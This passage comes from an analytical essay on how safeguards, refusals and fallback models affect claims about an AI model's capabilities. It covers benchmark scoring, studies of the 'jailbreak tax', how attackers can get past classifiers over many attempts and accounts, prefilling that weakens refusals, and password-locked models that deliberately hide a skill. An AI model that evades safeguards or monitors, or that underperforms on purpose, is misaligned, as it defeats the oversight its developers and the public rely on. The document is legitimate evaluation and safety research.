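Both versions of the ability require that a working prompt exist, but neither limits the time or effort needed to find it. Time and effort matter a great deal to an attacker, so the elicitor-relative account of capability includes the elicitor's budget. Harding and Sharadin leave claims about what people can do with a model to another paper, but they note that such claims can differ from claims about what the model can do. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with the help of a model that can't create it on its own.

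### What counts as the same model

These verdicts depend on treating the filter as a condition of the test and the trained refusal as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin treat the model as a function that takes a list of tokens and scores how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. Producing text also requires a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and a rule for choosing a token from the scores, often with a "temperature" setting that controls how random the choice is. They exclude these from the model because researchers vary them from test to test. They also exclude the hardware, because people don't usually say that GPT-4 can do something only on particular chips.

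They call their rule of thumb about what stays the same across tests the "fixed point" perspective. By extension, they would treat a model and the software around it as a new model when that software is complicated enough, for instance when it chains many model calls together. On their account, however, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model, with a single list of general abilities and two lists of deployment-specific ones.

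*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its code-writing model Codex, gives an older definition that allows for retraining. An appendix counts a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity, "possibly latent", to perform it. The model qualifies if someone can get it to perform the task by engineering the prompt, by fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, or by "model surgery" (direct changes to its internals). Other techniques count if they draw on latent capabilities and don't add new ones. A model also qualifies if it can perform another task that requires the first.

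The researchers needed a broad definition to detect when Codex was performing below its ability. They placed three solved examples before each of 158 programming problems, and in one version the examples contained subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider in larger models. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The researchers concluded that Codex could write better code than it was writing, and described it as "trying" to continue the preceding text, bugs included, more than to help the user. A model that refuses a request also does less than it could, but its developer intends this.

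The requirement to draw on latent capabilities without adding new ones is circular, because anyone who could tell latent capabilities from new ones wouldn't need the definition. The limit on the amount of data is easier to apply, though the appendix gives no number. The choice of definition matters most when no prompt gets around a refusal but an hour of retraining removes it. The original model had the skill under the Codex definition if the retraining only uncovered it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training, so it would probably call this one absent. Harding and Sharadin, who count the retrained model as a different one, would take the result only as indirect evidence about the original. Experiments in which researchers hide a skill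 and then recover it by training bear on which definition is most sensible.

### Filters as masks, fallbacks as finks

Philosophers have argued for decades about unexercised powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet has the general ability to serve but not the specific one. At the service line with a racquet and ball, she has both. The entry also describes Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow abilities, which depend only on a person's internal makeup, and wide abilities, which also depend on the surroundings, so exact duplicates must have the same narrow abilities. Vihvelin's distinction fits Fable 5 and Mythos 5 well because they share their weights and differ only in what surrounds them.

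The literature on dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass, describes more exactly how a power can be hidden. On a simple account, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the standard counterexamples to it. A mask blocks the effect but leaves the disposition in place, as packing material does when it keeps a fragile glass from breaking. A fink changes the disposition itself at the moment of testing. For example, a device might detect that a conductor is about to touch a live wire and make the wire dead, so the wire never conducts when anyone checks.

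A filter on a model's answers is a mask, because the model produces the answer and the filter stops it from reaching the user. A filter on requests acts earlier, by stopping the request from reaching the model, more like a guard who keeps people from striking a fragile glass. The fallback in Fable 5 resembles a fink when we consider the product as a whole, because a dangerous request causes the product to replace its strong model with a weaker one. The strong model itself does not change.

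Anthropic could find some philosophical support for saying that Fable 5 lacks the dangerous capability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. Similarly, Fable 5 could be unable to attack software when asked, but able to when asked without the classifiers. David Lewis's view counts against this. He held that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, and an unpacked duplicate of the glass clearly would break when struck. But some dispositions do seem to depend on the surroundings. A key, for example, can no longer open a front door after the owner changes the lock. Both descriptions of Fable 5 can be accurate if they state the conditions.

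A trained refusal is harder to treat as a mask because it is inside the weights. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, argues that nothing in an object's own makeup can fink its dispositions. If this is also true of masks, a model whose weights made it refuse under every possible prompt would lack the disposition to answer. Other philosophers, including Randolph Clarke and Michael Fara, accept internal finks. They can point to the part of the object that normally gives it the power. A man with a weightlifter's muscles seems strong even if some other feature of his body stops him from lifting anything, and by analogy a model that has learned the chemistry seems able to explain it. We don't have to choose between these views for current models, because some prompts get past their refusals.

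### A model that cannot try

Harding and Sharadin admit that a perfect refusal would also cause trouble for the conditional definition. Keith Lehrer raised the same problem for humans in 1968, imagining someone with a pathological aversion to small red candies, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it. Under the definition he has the ability to take one, though he seems to lack it. Likewise, a model that never attempted hate speech under any prompt might still succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin are inclined to say that training a model to refuse this completely removes the ability, though they doubt that a claim about what such a model would do if it "tried" is definitely true or false.

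Their revised test comes from Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues. Someone can do a thing if she would do it by trying some action that is practically available to her. A nervous dancer may flail when she tries to dance but dance well when she tries to do something else. Amazon's researchers may have found a case of this in Fable 5, where repairing code was available to the model but searching for flaws was not. Even if the model always refused to search for flaws, it would still have the ability to find them as long as it was willing to fix them.

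The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Mandelkern and colleagues never say what makes an action practically available, so they don't explain why the candy is available to other people and not to Lehrer's man. For text models, Harding and Sharadin answer that an action is available to the extent that the model is likely, given the input and the other conditions, to produce text that carries it out. Availability is then a matter of degree, and under plain random sampling it is never quite zero. One still has to decide how unlikely an attempt must be before the action counts as unavailable, and the answer varies with who is writing the prompts.

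Replacing the conditional with a disposition, so that an ability is a disposition to succeed when one tries, doesn't help much. Vetter and Jaster (2017) show in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this approach has some of the same problems. Clarke adds that if something I don't control would stop me from using my capacity, then in an ordinary sense it isn't up to me whether I use it. It is unclear what "up to me" would mean for a model, but much clearer for a user, who may face a filter he can't remove or evade. Clarke's objection therefore supports counting the filter in claims about what users can do, but leaves open what to say about the weights.

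Lehrer's man is the best match for a trained refusal in a current model. He is averse to how the candy looks, so he would probably eat it in the dark, or if somebody dyed it green. A person who can eat a candy only in the dark is still able to eat it. A jailbreak changes how a request appears to the model, much as darkness or dye changes how the candy looks to him.

A company might want to describe its model's refusals as moral incapacity, a matter of character. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Moral incapacity* (an older essay put online in 2010), discusses what we mean when we say, usually as praise, that somebody could not have done a certain thing. *Moral incapacity and deliberation* (1999) discusses Martin Luther's claim that he could do no other, and explains that Williams separates moral from psychological incapacity by the role of deliberation. Some critics doubt that a person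 like Luther is really incapable. It is doubtful that a model's refusal rests on deliberation in the sense Williams needs, and brief retraining can remove it. But even a real moral incapacity is not a lack of skill. Luther knew the words of a recantation. A pharmacist who could never knowingly help a poisoner still knows which drugs are lethal, and may name them if someone lies to her well enough.

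## Public benchmark scores when some questions are refused

Harding and Sharadin would discard a refusal before scoring a test, because the model wasn't trying. A company that runs a public leaderboard can't do this so easily, because its readers want to know which product to use, and most of them are typical users, who accept a refusal. If a product blocks a tenth of the questions in a test, the company still has to publish a score, which depends on how it treats the blocked questions.

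### Three scores from one test

Suppose a test has 200 questions. A safety classifier blocks 20 of them. The main model answers the other 180 and gets 162 right, and a weaker fallback model gets 14 of the blocked 20 right. These invented results give three different scores:

| Treatment of blocked questions | Calculation | Score | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 162 / 200 | 81% | The product without a fallback |
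| Leave them out | 162 / 180 | 90% | The main model on the questions it answers |
| Use the fallback model's answers | (162 + 14) / 200 | 88% | The whole service |

A programmer who uses the model through an API without turning on the fallback would get the system that scored 81%, while someone using an app with automatic fallback would get the one that scored 88%. Neither score measures the main model alone, and a strong fallback model can hide how often the main model is unavailable.

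The 90% is the score of the weights only if the blocked questions are about as hard for the main model as the others. The model might have got none of the 20 right, or all of them, so its score on the full test could be anywhere from 81% to 91%. That range is narrow because the classifier blocked few questions. If it had blocked half of them, the range would be 50 points wide, and the only way to narrow it would be to run the model with its safeguards off.

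Leaving questions out also makes comparisons unfair, because a rival model that answered all 200 is scored on a different set. An operator can fix this by scoring the rival on the same 180 questions.

### What the leaderboards did

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on a composite "Intelligence Index", gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in June, the highest of any model (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The score included answers from a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the tasks that the safeguards blocked. These were about 8% of the index's tasks, most of them science questions. On a separate page about its test of office work, the company put the share at 2%.

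The company also names the fallback in its listings. The entry for Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, reads "Claude Fable 5.1 (Xhigh, Default Fallback)", where "Xhigh" is the amount of reasoning the tester asked for. Readers can tell from the label that the score belongs to a service made up of several models. Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output text for Fable 5.1. That figure can't be compared with June's 8%, which was a share of tasks.

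Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a proprietary model's score may be lower if every available API for the model blocks a question, though the company says the effect is not material. Its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, includes a "not attempted" grade. One of the test's two components is the hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answered among those it did not get right.

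A block graded "not attempted" would therefore lower both accuracy and the hallucination rate. In the invented test, the main model gave 18 wrong answers and the classifier blocked 20 questions, so the hallucination rate would be 18/38, or 47%. If the fallback model answered all 20 blocked questions and got six wrong, the rate would be 24/24, or 100%. The higher rate would make the service with the fallback look far more prone to making things up, even though it gives more right answers.

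Vals AI, another testing company, published scores with and without the fallback. According to its *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions that the company ran the model with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, gives both sets of results. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

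Those two GPQA scores also show roughly how many questions the safeguards blocked. Opus 4.8 must have supplied the difference between the scores, so the safeguards blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. They can't have blocked more than 44.4%, since Fable 5 itself answered 55.56% correctly. Fable 5 therefore scored at least 89% on the questions it did answer, so its 94th place is a misleading measure of its ability in science.

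Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to work out all three scores. Terminal-Bench tests how well a model works at a computer's command line. SRE Bench, judging by its name, tests site reliability engineering, which means keeping online services running. The "left out" column below is calculated from the company's figures.

| Test | Tasks with fallback help | Counted as failures | Left out | Fallback's result used |
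|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 79.0% | 86.5% | 85.0% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 10.7% | 41.8% | 22.9% |

On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 scores 11%, 23% or 42% in the same set of runs, depending on how tasks that used a fallback model are counted. The 42% comes from 28 successes on 67 tasks, which may have been easier than the rest. Runs that used a fallback succeeded on 32 of the other 195 tasks, or 16%. The gap between 42% and 16% could mean that Fable 5.1 is much better than its fallbacks at this work, or that the safeguards tend to stop the harder tasks. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

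The operators of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that a model carries out by itself, handled the comparison problem more carefully. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of these tasks, often with a switch to Opus 4.8 partway through. Only a separate log recorded the switch, so the operators had to search it to learn which model had done the work. They compared the models on the tasks that Fable 5 had finished alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Over all tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%.

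A score can be missing for reasons unrelated to refusals. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required users to let the company keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its private questions.

### Restricted and unrestricted scores from the developer

Outsiders had no public access to Mythos 5, so only Anthropic could publish many scores for both. In its system card, Anthropic wrote that it chose which version to test "depending on context". Mythos 5 represented the model's underlying capabilities and Fable 5 the experience of the general public. Only four tests in the summary table have a score for each. They appear here with some tests for which Anthropic reported Mythos 5 alone:

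| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 with fallback | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (a harder version) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding a program) | 84–93% | Not reported | 79–88% |
| BioMysteryBench, hard questions | 46.1% | Not reported | 40% |
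| Organic chemistry | 90.1% | Not reported | 86.2% |
| OSS-Fuzz (finding a flaw that crashes a program) | 80.0% | Not reported | 61.5% |

Fable 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at ordinary programming, where the classifiers rarely act. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of its trials triggered a block, and Opus 4.8 finished them. Fable 5 scored 84.3%. It would have scored about 86.9% if the blocked trials had been a random fifth of the test and Opus 4.8 had done as well on them as it did overall. Changing models partway through a task may have lowered the score, or Mythos 5's advantage may be larger on the kind of task that triggers a block. The difference could also be chance, since the margin of error on about 445 trials is more than three points either way.

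In ProgramBench, a model gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write code that behaves the same way. Anthropic reported no separate score for Fable 5 because its cybersecurity classifiers block this whole category of task. People also rebuild old programs for innocent reasons, but when a typical user asks Fable 5 to do it, Opus 4.8 does the work instead.

Anthropic's life-science results are likewise for Mythos 5. A chemist with an ordinary account can't count on the 90.1% score and should probably expect something closer to Opus 4.8's 86.2%. For most of its tests of help with biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without learning to refuse harmful ones. That is a sensible way to test what the weights could do if misused, but the results don't show what a customer gets.

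Developers' scores and outsiders' scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to safeguards. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Anthropic reported 59.0% for Mythos 5 without tools, while Artificial Analysis reported 53% for Fable 5 with fallback on 9% of questions. Most of the six-point gap probably comes from how the two companies ran the exam rather than from the safeguards, because Opus 4.8 also scored about four points lower in Artificial Analysis's test than in Anthropic's.

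### Harmless work that the product won't do

A false positive is a harmless request that a classifier blocks, such as the protein question from June. Anthropic had expected some false positives. It wrote in the system card that it had favored robust, broad classifiers "in order to launch Fable more quickly" and would make them more precise later.

After Anthropic added the extra cybersecurity classifier in July, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* found that Fable 5 scored 54.8% on Mercor's software engineering test, about 10 points lower than before. Nearly all of the loss was in the half of the test where the model has to find faults in running software from its logs and measurements. The score on that half fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while the score for building connections between programs fell by only two points. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier. Its test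 of professional office work supports this, since Fable 5 solved 243 of the 480 tasks there, compared with 246 before.

Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards in August, but Fable 5.1 still refused many biology tasks in September. LatchBio, which makes benchmarks for biological data analysis, found that refusals were the dominant pattern in 10,552 runs. Fable 5.1 answered only seven of the 100 tasks in one therapeutics benchmark, and it refused every long task. It nearly always refused work on how viruses escape immunity, which Anthropic presumably meant to block, but it also refused to interpret how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. It never refused tasks about zebrafish or mice.

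The August change is compatible with these refusals, because a filter can let through far more everyday biology questions and still stop most of a specialist's work. Some of these blocks may fall within Anthropic's deliberate safety margin rather than being errors, but the biologist's loss is the same either way.

Refusals affect long tasks most because a filter that checks repeatedly has more chances to flag something. If a filter had a 2% chance of flagging each step of a harmless task, independently of the other steps, a 50-step task would finish without a flag only 36% of the time. In LatchBio's ordinary biology tests, most refusals came after the model had started the analysis, and the typical refusal came after four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output. LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback so that users don't lose the work already done.

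The model did well in the work that LatchBio saw. In one task, it corrected for a tool's default setting that would have admitted genetic changes too small to count, while Opus 5 did not. So the weights can do some harmless biology that the product will not do for a typical user. On the therapeutics benchmark, a user without a fallback could succeed on at most 7% of the tasks, however capable the model is. With a fallback, the user loses only the difference in performance between the two models on the blocked tasks. That difference may be small, but it is often the reason for choosing the stronger model.

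### Counting only what users receive

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that evaluators should report how much of a model's capability reaches its users. This seems right for anyone choosing a product. A score taken with the safeguards off would not have shown any of Mercor's 10-point drop, which the company attributes to a filter rather than a change in the model, but people who used Fable 5 to debug live systems would have noticed it.

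A delivered score predicts a user's experience only if the test resembles that user's work. Fallbacks were rare across all sessions, according to Anthropic, but they affected around 40% of the questions in GPQA Diamond and, with Fable 5.1, 74% of the tasks in SRE Bench. The average fallback rate across all customers is therefore of little use to a geneticist. The score also needs a date because the developer can retune the classifiers at any time. Artificial Analysis's label includes the fallback setting but not the version of the classifiers.

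Delivered scores are a poor guide to what the same product will do for somebody who persists. Most benchmarks ask each question in fixed wording and treat a block as final, so they measure only the typical user's success rate. LatchBio's results show that a small change in setup can alter that rate. On one of its benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in one harness (the software that passes tasks to the model and runs its commands) and 16.8% in another, though nobody was trying to evade the refusals. A product that scores zero on a dangerous task under plain questioning may therefore score well above zero for a persistent outsider who is trying to evade them.

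## How well jailbroken models perform: two sets of experiments

An outsider who gets past a product's safeguards may still get a bad answer, and even a detailed answer can be wrong. A jailbreak prompt is often longer and stranger than the plain question, which may make the model perform worse.

Researchers call this loss of performance the jailbreak tax. Suppose a model gets 80% of a set of questions right when someone asks them plainly, and 60% with a jailbreak. The absolute loss is 20 percentage points. The relative loss is a quarter, because the model has lost 20 of its original 80:

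> relative loss = (score without the jailbreak − score with it) / score without the jailbreak

The same 20-point loss would be half the score of a model that started at 40%. The relative figure is better for comparing models with different starting scores, but it can hide how well a jailbroken model still performs. A strong model that loses a quarter of its score may still outscore a weak model that loses nothing.

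### Models made to refuse arithmetic

The jailbreak tax is hard to measure on dangerous questions. Few people can judge the quality of bomb-making instructions, and even an expert couldn't tell how much better the model would have done without the jailbreak, because without it the model refuses. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

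The researchers used three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. In one set of tests, they gave the models hidden instructions not to answer questions about biology or mathematics. In another, they retrained the two smaller models to refuse. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on Anthropic's existing refusal training and reworded school arithmetic problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking. They also wrote a version about unicorns and magic potions, to check that a strange subject did not by itself cause mistakes.

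The 70-billion-parameter model refused more than 99% of the mathematics questions under the hidden instructions. The researchers then tried eight jailbreaks on five benchmarks, which covered biosecurity questions and mathematics from grade school to competition level. The jailbreak that hurt accuracy most reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school problems by about nine tenths. The model normally gets 93.9% of these problems right, so with that jailbreak it would have been right on only about 8% of those it answered.

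Other methods barely lowered the model's scores. Retraining it to answer again largely restored them, and so did telling it to ignore the hidden instructions. The refusals had therefore left the skill in place, and the jailbreaks caused the losses. This supports Harding and Sharadin's view of refusal training, although the researchers had only just added most of these refusals, and a developer's refusals may change a model more deeply. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had its original refusals, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

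In one example, a model correctly worked out that one cargo worker earned 20 kilograms more than another. It refused to solve the same problem when the cargo was contraband. After a jailbreak, it showed detailed working but gave the wrong answer, 7. A test that only checked for refusals would have counted this as a success for the attacker.

The researchers found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy. Accuracy did not clearly fall more on harder problems than on easy ones. The reduction was about the same for the largest and smallest Llama models.

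### Stronger Claude models lost less

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reached a different conclusion about model strength. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards through Anthropic's bug bounty or government institutes. The models answered harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science benchmarks.

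For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score. They did the same without a jailbreak, so the comparison is fair, and it resembles what a persistent outsider would do. These are the results for the weakest and strongest models, with the losses calculated from the published scores:

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6, plain | Opus 4.6, jailbroken | Loss |
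|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 25% |

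The jailbroken scores are averages over all 28 jailbreaks, and Opus 4.6 was at its maximum thinking setting. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score (20.4 points) and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% (7.1 points). The models in between followed the same trend, with losses of about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Opus 4.5.

Nearly two thirds of Opus 4.6's 7.7% comes from the cloning benchmark. Without it, the mean would be about 3.5%. The cloning scores are all multiples of one thirty-third, so the benchmark probably has only about 33 questions, and a few lucky or unlucky answers can change a model's score a lot.

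Jailbroken Opus 4.6 also beat plain Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks, so an outsider would do better with a jailbroken strong model than with a weaker one that answers freely. This won't hold for every pair of models. Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by only about four points on Anthropic's organic chemistry test, so an attacker whose jailbreak lowered Fable 5's performance by 7.7% would have done better to accept the fallback to Opus 4.8. On the Firefox attack test, where the lead was tenfold, the attacker would still be far ahead even if the jailbreak lowered performance by 40%.

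Performance fell more on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that need recall. The average drop across models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where thinking before answering helps most, and 12.0% on WMDP, where it helps least. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because it rests on only five benchmarks. They propose that handling a complicated jailbreak may use up capacity the model needs for reasoning, but they did not test this.

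They also ran a preliminary test of longer work, in which Opus 4.6 had to complete open-ended biology tasks by using tools and delegating parts of the work to other agents. They used a helpful-only version of the model so that ordinary refusals would not affect the result. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak, and nine jailbreaks reduced that score by 40% on average. The reductions ranged from almost nothing to three quarters.

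It isn't clear whether 40% overstates or understates the loss. An attacker who designed a jailbreak for long tasks would probably lose less performance. But in the jailbreaks meant to disguise the agent's work, a quarter to three quarters of its steps remained in plain text, where a monitor would have caught them. Hiding every step might have reduced performance further.

### Why the studies may disagree about model size

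The models in the two studies hardly overlap in strength. The largest Llama model scored 82.8% on biosecurity questions from WMDP, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the later study, scored 82.2%. The two teams asked the questions differently, so the comparison is rough. But the tax may be high for all models up to about this level and shrink only above it, in which case both findings are right.

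The two studies also used different jailbreaks. In the earlier study, the largest losses came from methods in which another language model rewrote the prompt. The researchers told that model not to change the question, but if the rewrite lost part of it, even a very capable target model could not recover it. The jailbreaks in the later study followed fixed patterns, and 19 of the 28 disguised the question in a way that a good enough model could undo. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three models and found that accuracy closely tracked whether the model had recovered the question. A stronger model would naturally lose less accuracy to such disguises.

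The teams also measured accuracy differently. Nikolić and colleagues looked only at the questions a jailbroken model answered, while the later team divided correct answers by all the questions. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right without a jailbreak. With one, it answers 50 and gets 40 of them right. Its accuracy is still 80% by the first method, so there is no tax, but it falls to 40% by the second, a tax of one half. If weaker models more often fail to produce any usable answer, the second method will show a larger tax for them and the first won't.

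### What multiple-choice questions leave out

A model that understands nothing can still get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. This makes the tax look smaller than it is. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, then

> share known = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

On this assumption, Haiku 4.5 answered 76% of the WMDP questions correctly without guessing when asked plainly, and 40% when jailbroken. The correction raises its loss from 33% to 47%, but raises Opus 4.6's only from 2% to 3%.

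An attacker usually wants something longer than the answer to a multiple-choice question, such as a working program or a laboratory procedure, and small losses in accuracy can build up over a long task. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result, it succeeds in 36% of attempts. A jailbreak that lowered its accuracy on each step by 2%, to 93.1%, would cut its success rate by a third, to 24%. This is only an illustration, since real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, but it shows how a jailbreak could barely affect accuracy on single questions and still make a model much less likely to complete long tasks.

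Both studies also used stand-ins for dangerous questions. Zhu and colleagues assume that performance losses on harmless biology questions would also occur on harmful ones, and they tested only Claude models. Still, Anthropic's researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate how useful a jailbroken Claude is. They advise developers not to rely on a jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe to release.

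### Getting through and getting it right

Most of the 28 jailbreaks could not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the 7.7% average says little about the few that an attacker could use. The researchers measured this separately, with 25 harmful biology prompts on the three models that these classifiers protect:

| Jailbreaks | Share that got past the classifier | Relative loss of accuracy |
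|---|---|---|
| The strongest one | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| The next best | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Some of the most elaborate | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most of the rest | Near zero | From little to a lot |

The strongest jailbreak lowered Opus 4.6's score on the multiple-choice questions by only 2% at its maximum thinking setting. The jailbroken model did much worse on the long tasks, apparently because the jailbreak interfered with the agent's instructions, a problem an attacker could probably fix. Versions of the jailbreak that evaded the classifier more effectively did not produce worse answers, so a developer can't assume that better safeguards will force attackers to accept a less capable model.

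Let b be the chance that an attempt gets through, and c the chance that an answer is right once it does. The chance of a right answer on any one attempt is b × c. A classifier lowers b, and the jailbreak tax lowers c. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one right answer in n attempts is

> 1 − (1 − b × c)^n

The table uses invented values, and its first row counts any answer that gets through, right or wrong:

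| Chance of getting through (b) | Chance of being right (c) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Not counted | 18% | 87% |
| 2% | 80% | 15% | 80% |
| 2% | 60% | 11% | 70% |
| 1% | 80% | 8% | 55% |

If a safeguard stops 98% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. If the company closes the account after ten blocked attempts, the chance drops to 18%. An attacker with ten such accounts is back at 87%, so the ban's effectiveness depends on how well the company can stop the same person from signing up again.

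In this example, the jailbreak tax is a fairly small obstacle for an outsider who can recognize a right answer. When c falls from 80% to 60%, the outsider needs 58 attempts instead of 43 for an even chance of getting one. Someone who wants a program to crash a browser can test it by running it. But a person who wants a biological procedure may have no safe or cheap way to check it. The tax is a much bigger obstacle for that person, who will end up with several answers and not know which is right.

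The assumption of independence fails most clearly after a success. An outsider may need many attempts to find a universal jailbreak, but once one works, nearly every later request gets through, at least until the company notices and blocks the jailbreak. The 2% therefore applies while the outsider is still searching, and a figure like the 92–100% in the earlier table applies afterward.

For an outsider, whether the product "can" do something depends on the number of attempts. If the required rate is 50%, the product in the second row can't do the task for someone with ten attempts but can for someone with a hundred. A developer who says that a safeguarded model lacks a capability should therefore say how many attempts the claim covers and what happens to the account during them.

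### Prefilling and the choice of interface

Outsiders also differ in what the interface allows them to do. The main example is prefilling, which means writing the opening of the model's answer. Developers do this for ordinary purposes, such as making the answer start in a fixed format, but it can also change how often the model refuses, because refusal depends heavily on the answer's opening words.

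Anthropic's newer models return an error if a developer tries to prefill an answer. According to *Using the Messages API*, only Claude 4.5 and earlier models still accept a prefill, and the company has begun to withdraw those. The same page lists "fewer refusals" among the things developers may want from a prefill and must now get another way. *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms that both of those models return the error, as Fable 5 already did, so even a vetted customer of Mythos 5.1 can't prefill an answer.

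Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes one exception. If a refusal interrupts a model partway through an answer, a developer can pass the unfinished text to a fallback model to continue. The developer has to pass the text unchanged, so this doesn't restore the ability to choose the opening words.

Some other providers have been more permissive. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* describes a prefill feature. LiteLLM is software that connects programs to many companies' models, and its guide *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists DeepSeek and Mistral as supporting prefill. A tester's results may therefore depend on the company's interface as well as the model.

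This also affects how far the Anthropic experiments apply to the public. In several of the ten ways of asking, the researchers began the model's answer with a formatting mark, which the outsider they were imitating could not do as an ordinary customer of Opus 4.6. This probably had little effect on the scores. People who run the weights on their own computers, however, can always prefill, because they don't go through a company's interface.

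## Models trained to hide a skill and models never taught it

Someone with the weights can also retrain a model that refuses, as Nikolić and colleagues did with mathematics. They had tested their models beforehand, so they knew the skill was there. With a dangerous skill, there may be no earlier test, so if the skill appears after retraining, the model may have had it already or may have learned it from the retraining.

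### Locking a skill behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training models to hide skills. They trained each model on two sets of examples. In the first, each question came with a password and a strong model's answer. In the second, the same kind of question came without the password and with a poor answer from a much weaker model. The resulting "password-locked" model answers well only when the password is present. In the coding tests, a locked model with 7 billion weights wrote code about as badly without the password as a model with 1 billion.

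To learn the model's true skill, the researchers only had to test it with the password. They then tried to restore the skill by retraining, without using the password, and compared the two scores:

| Material for retraining | Skill restored |
|---|---|
| One good demonstration, on tasks with long answers | Often most of it |
| A few hundred good demonstrations, on multiple-choice questions | Most of it |
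| Any number of demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B | More than Llama 7B's own skill, but often far from all |
| No demonstrations, only a signal of right or wrong | Most of it in coding, much less in competition mathematics |

A worked solution gives the model more to learn from than a single-letter answer does, which may be why multiple-choice questions needed more examples. Weak demonstrations probably fell short because the model partly copied their mistakes. Relying on weak demonstrations is a problem for real safety tests. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by retraining it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Rewarding right answers failed in mathematics because the locked model, imitating a very poor mathematician, rarely produced a right answer to reward.

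Demonstrations in one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. But demonstrations in a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the rest.

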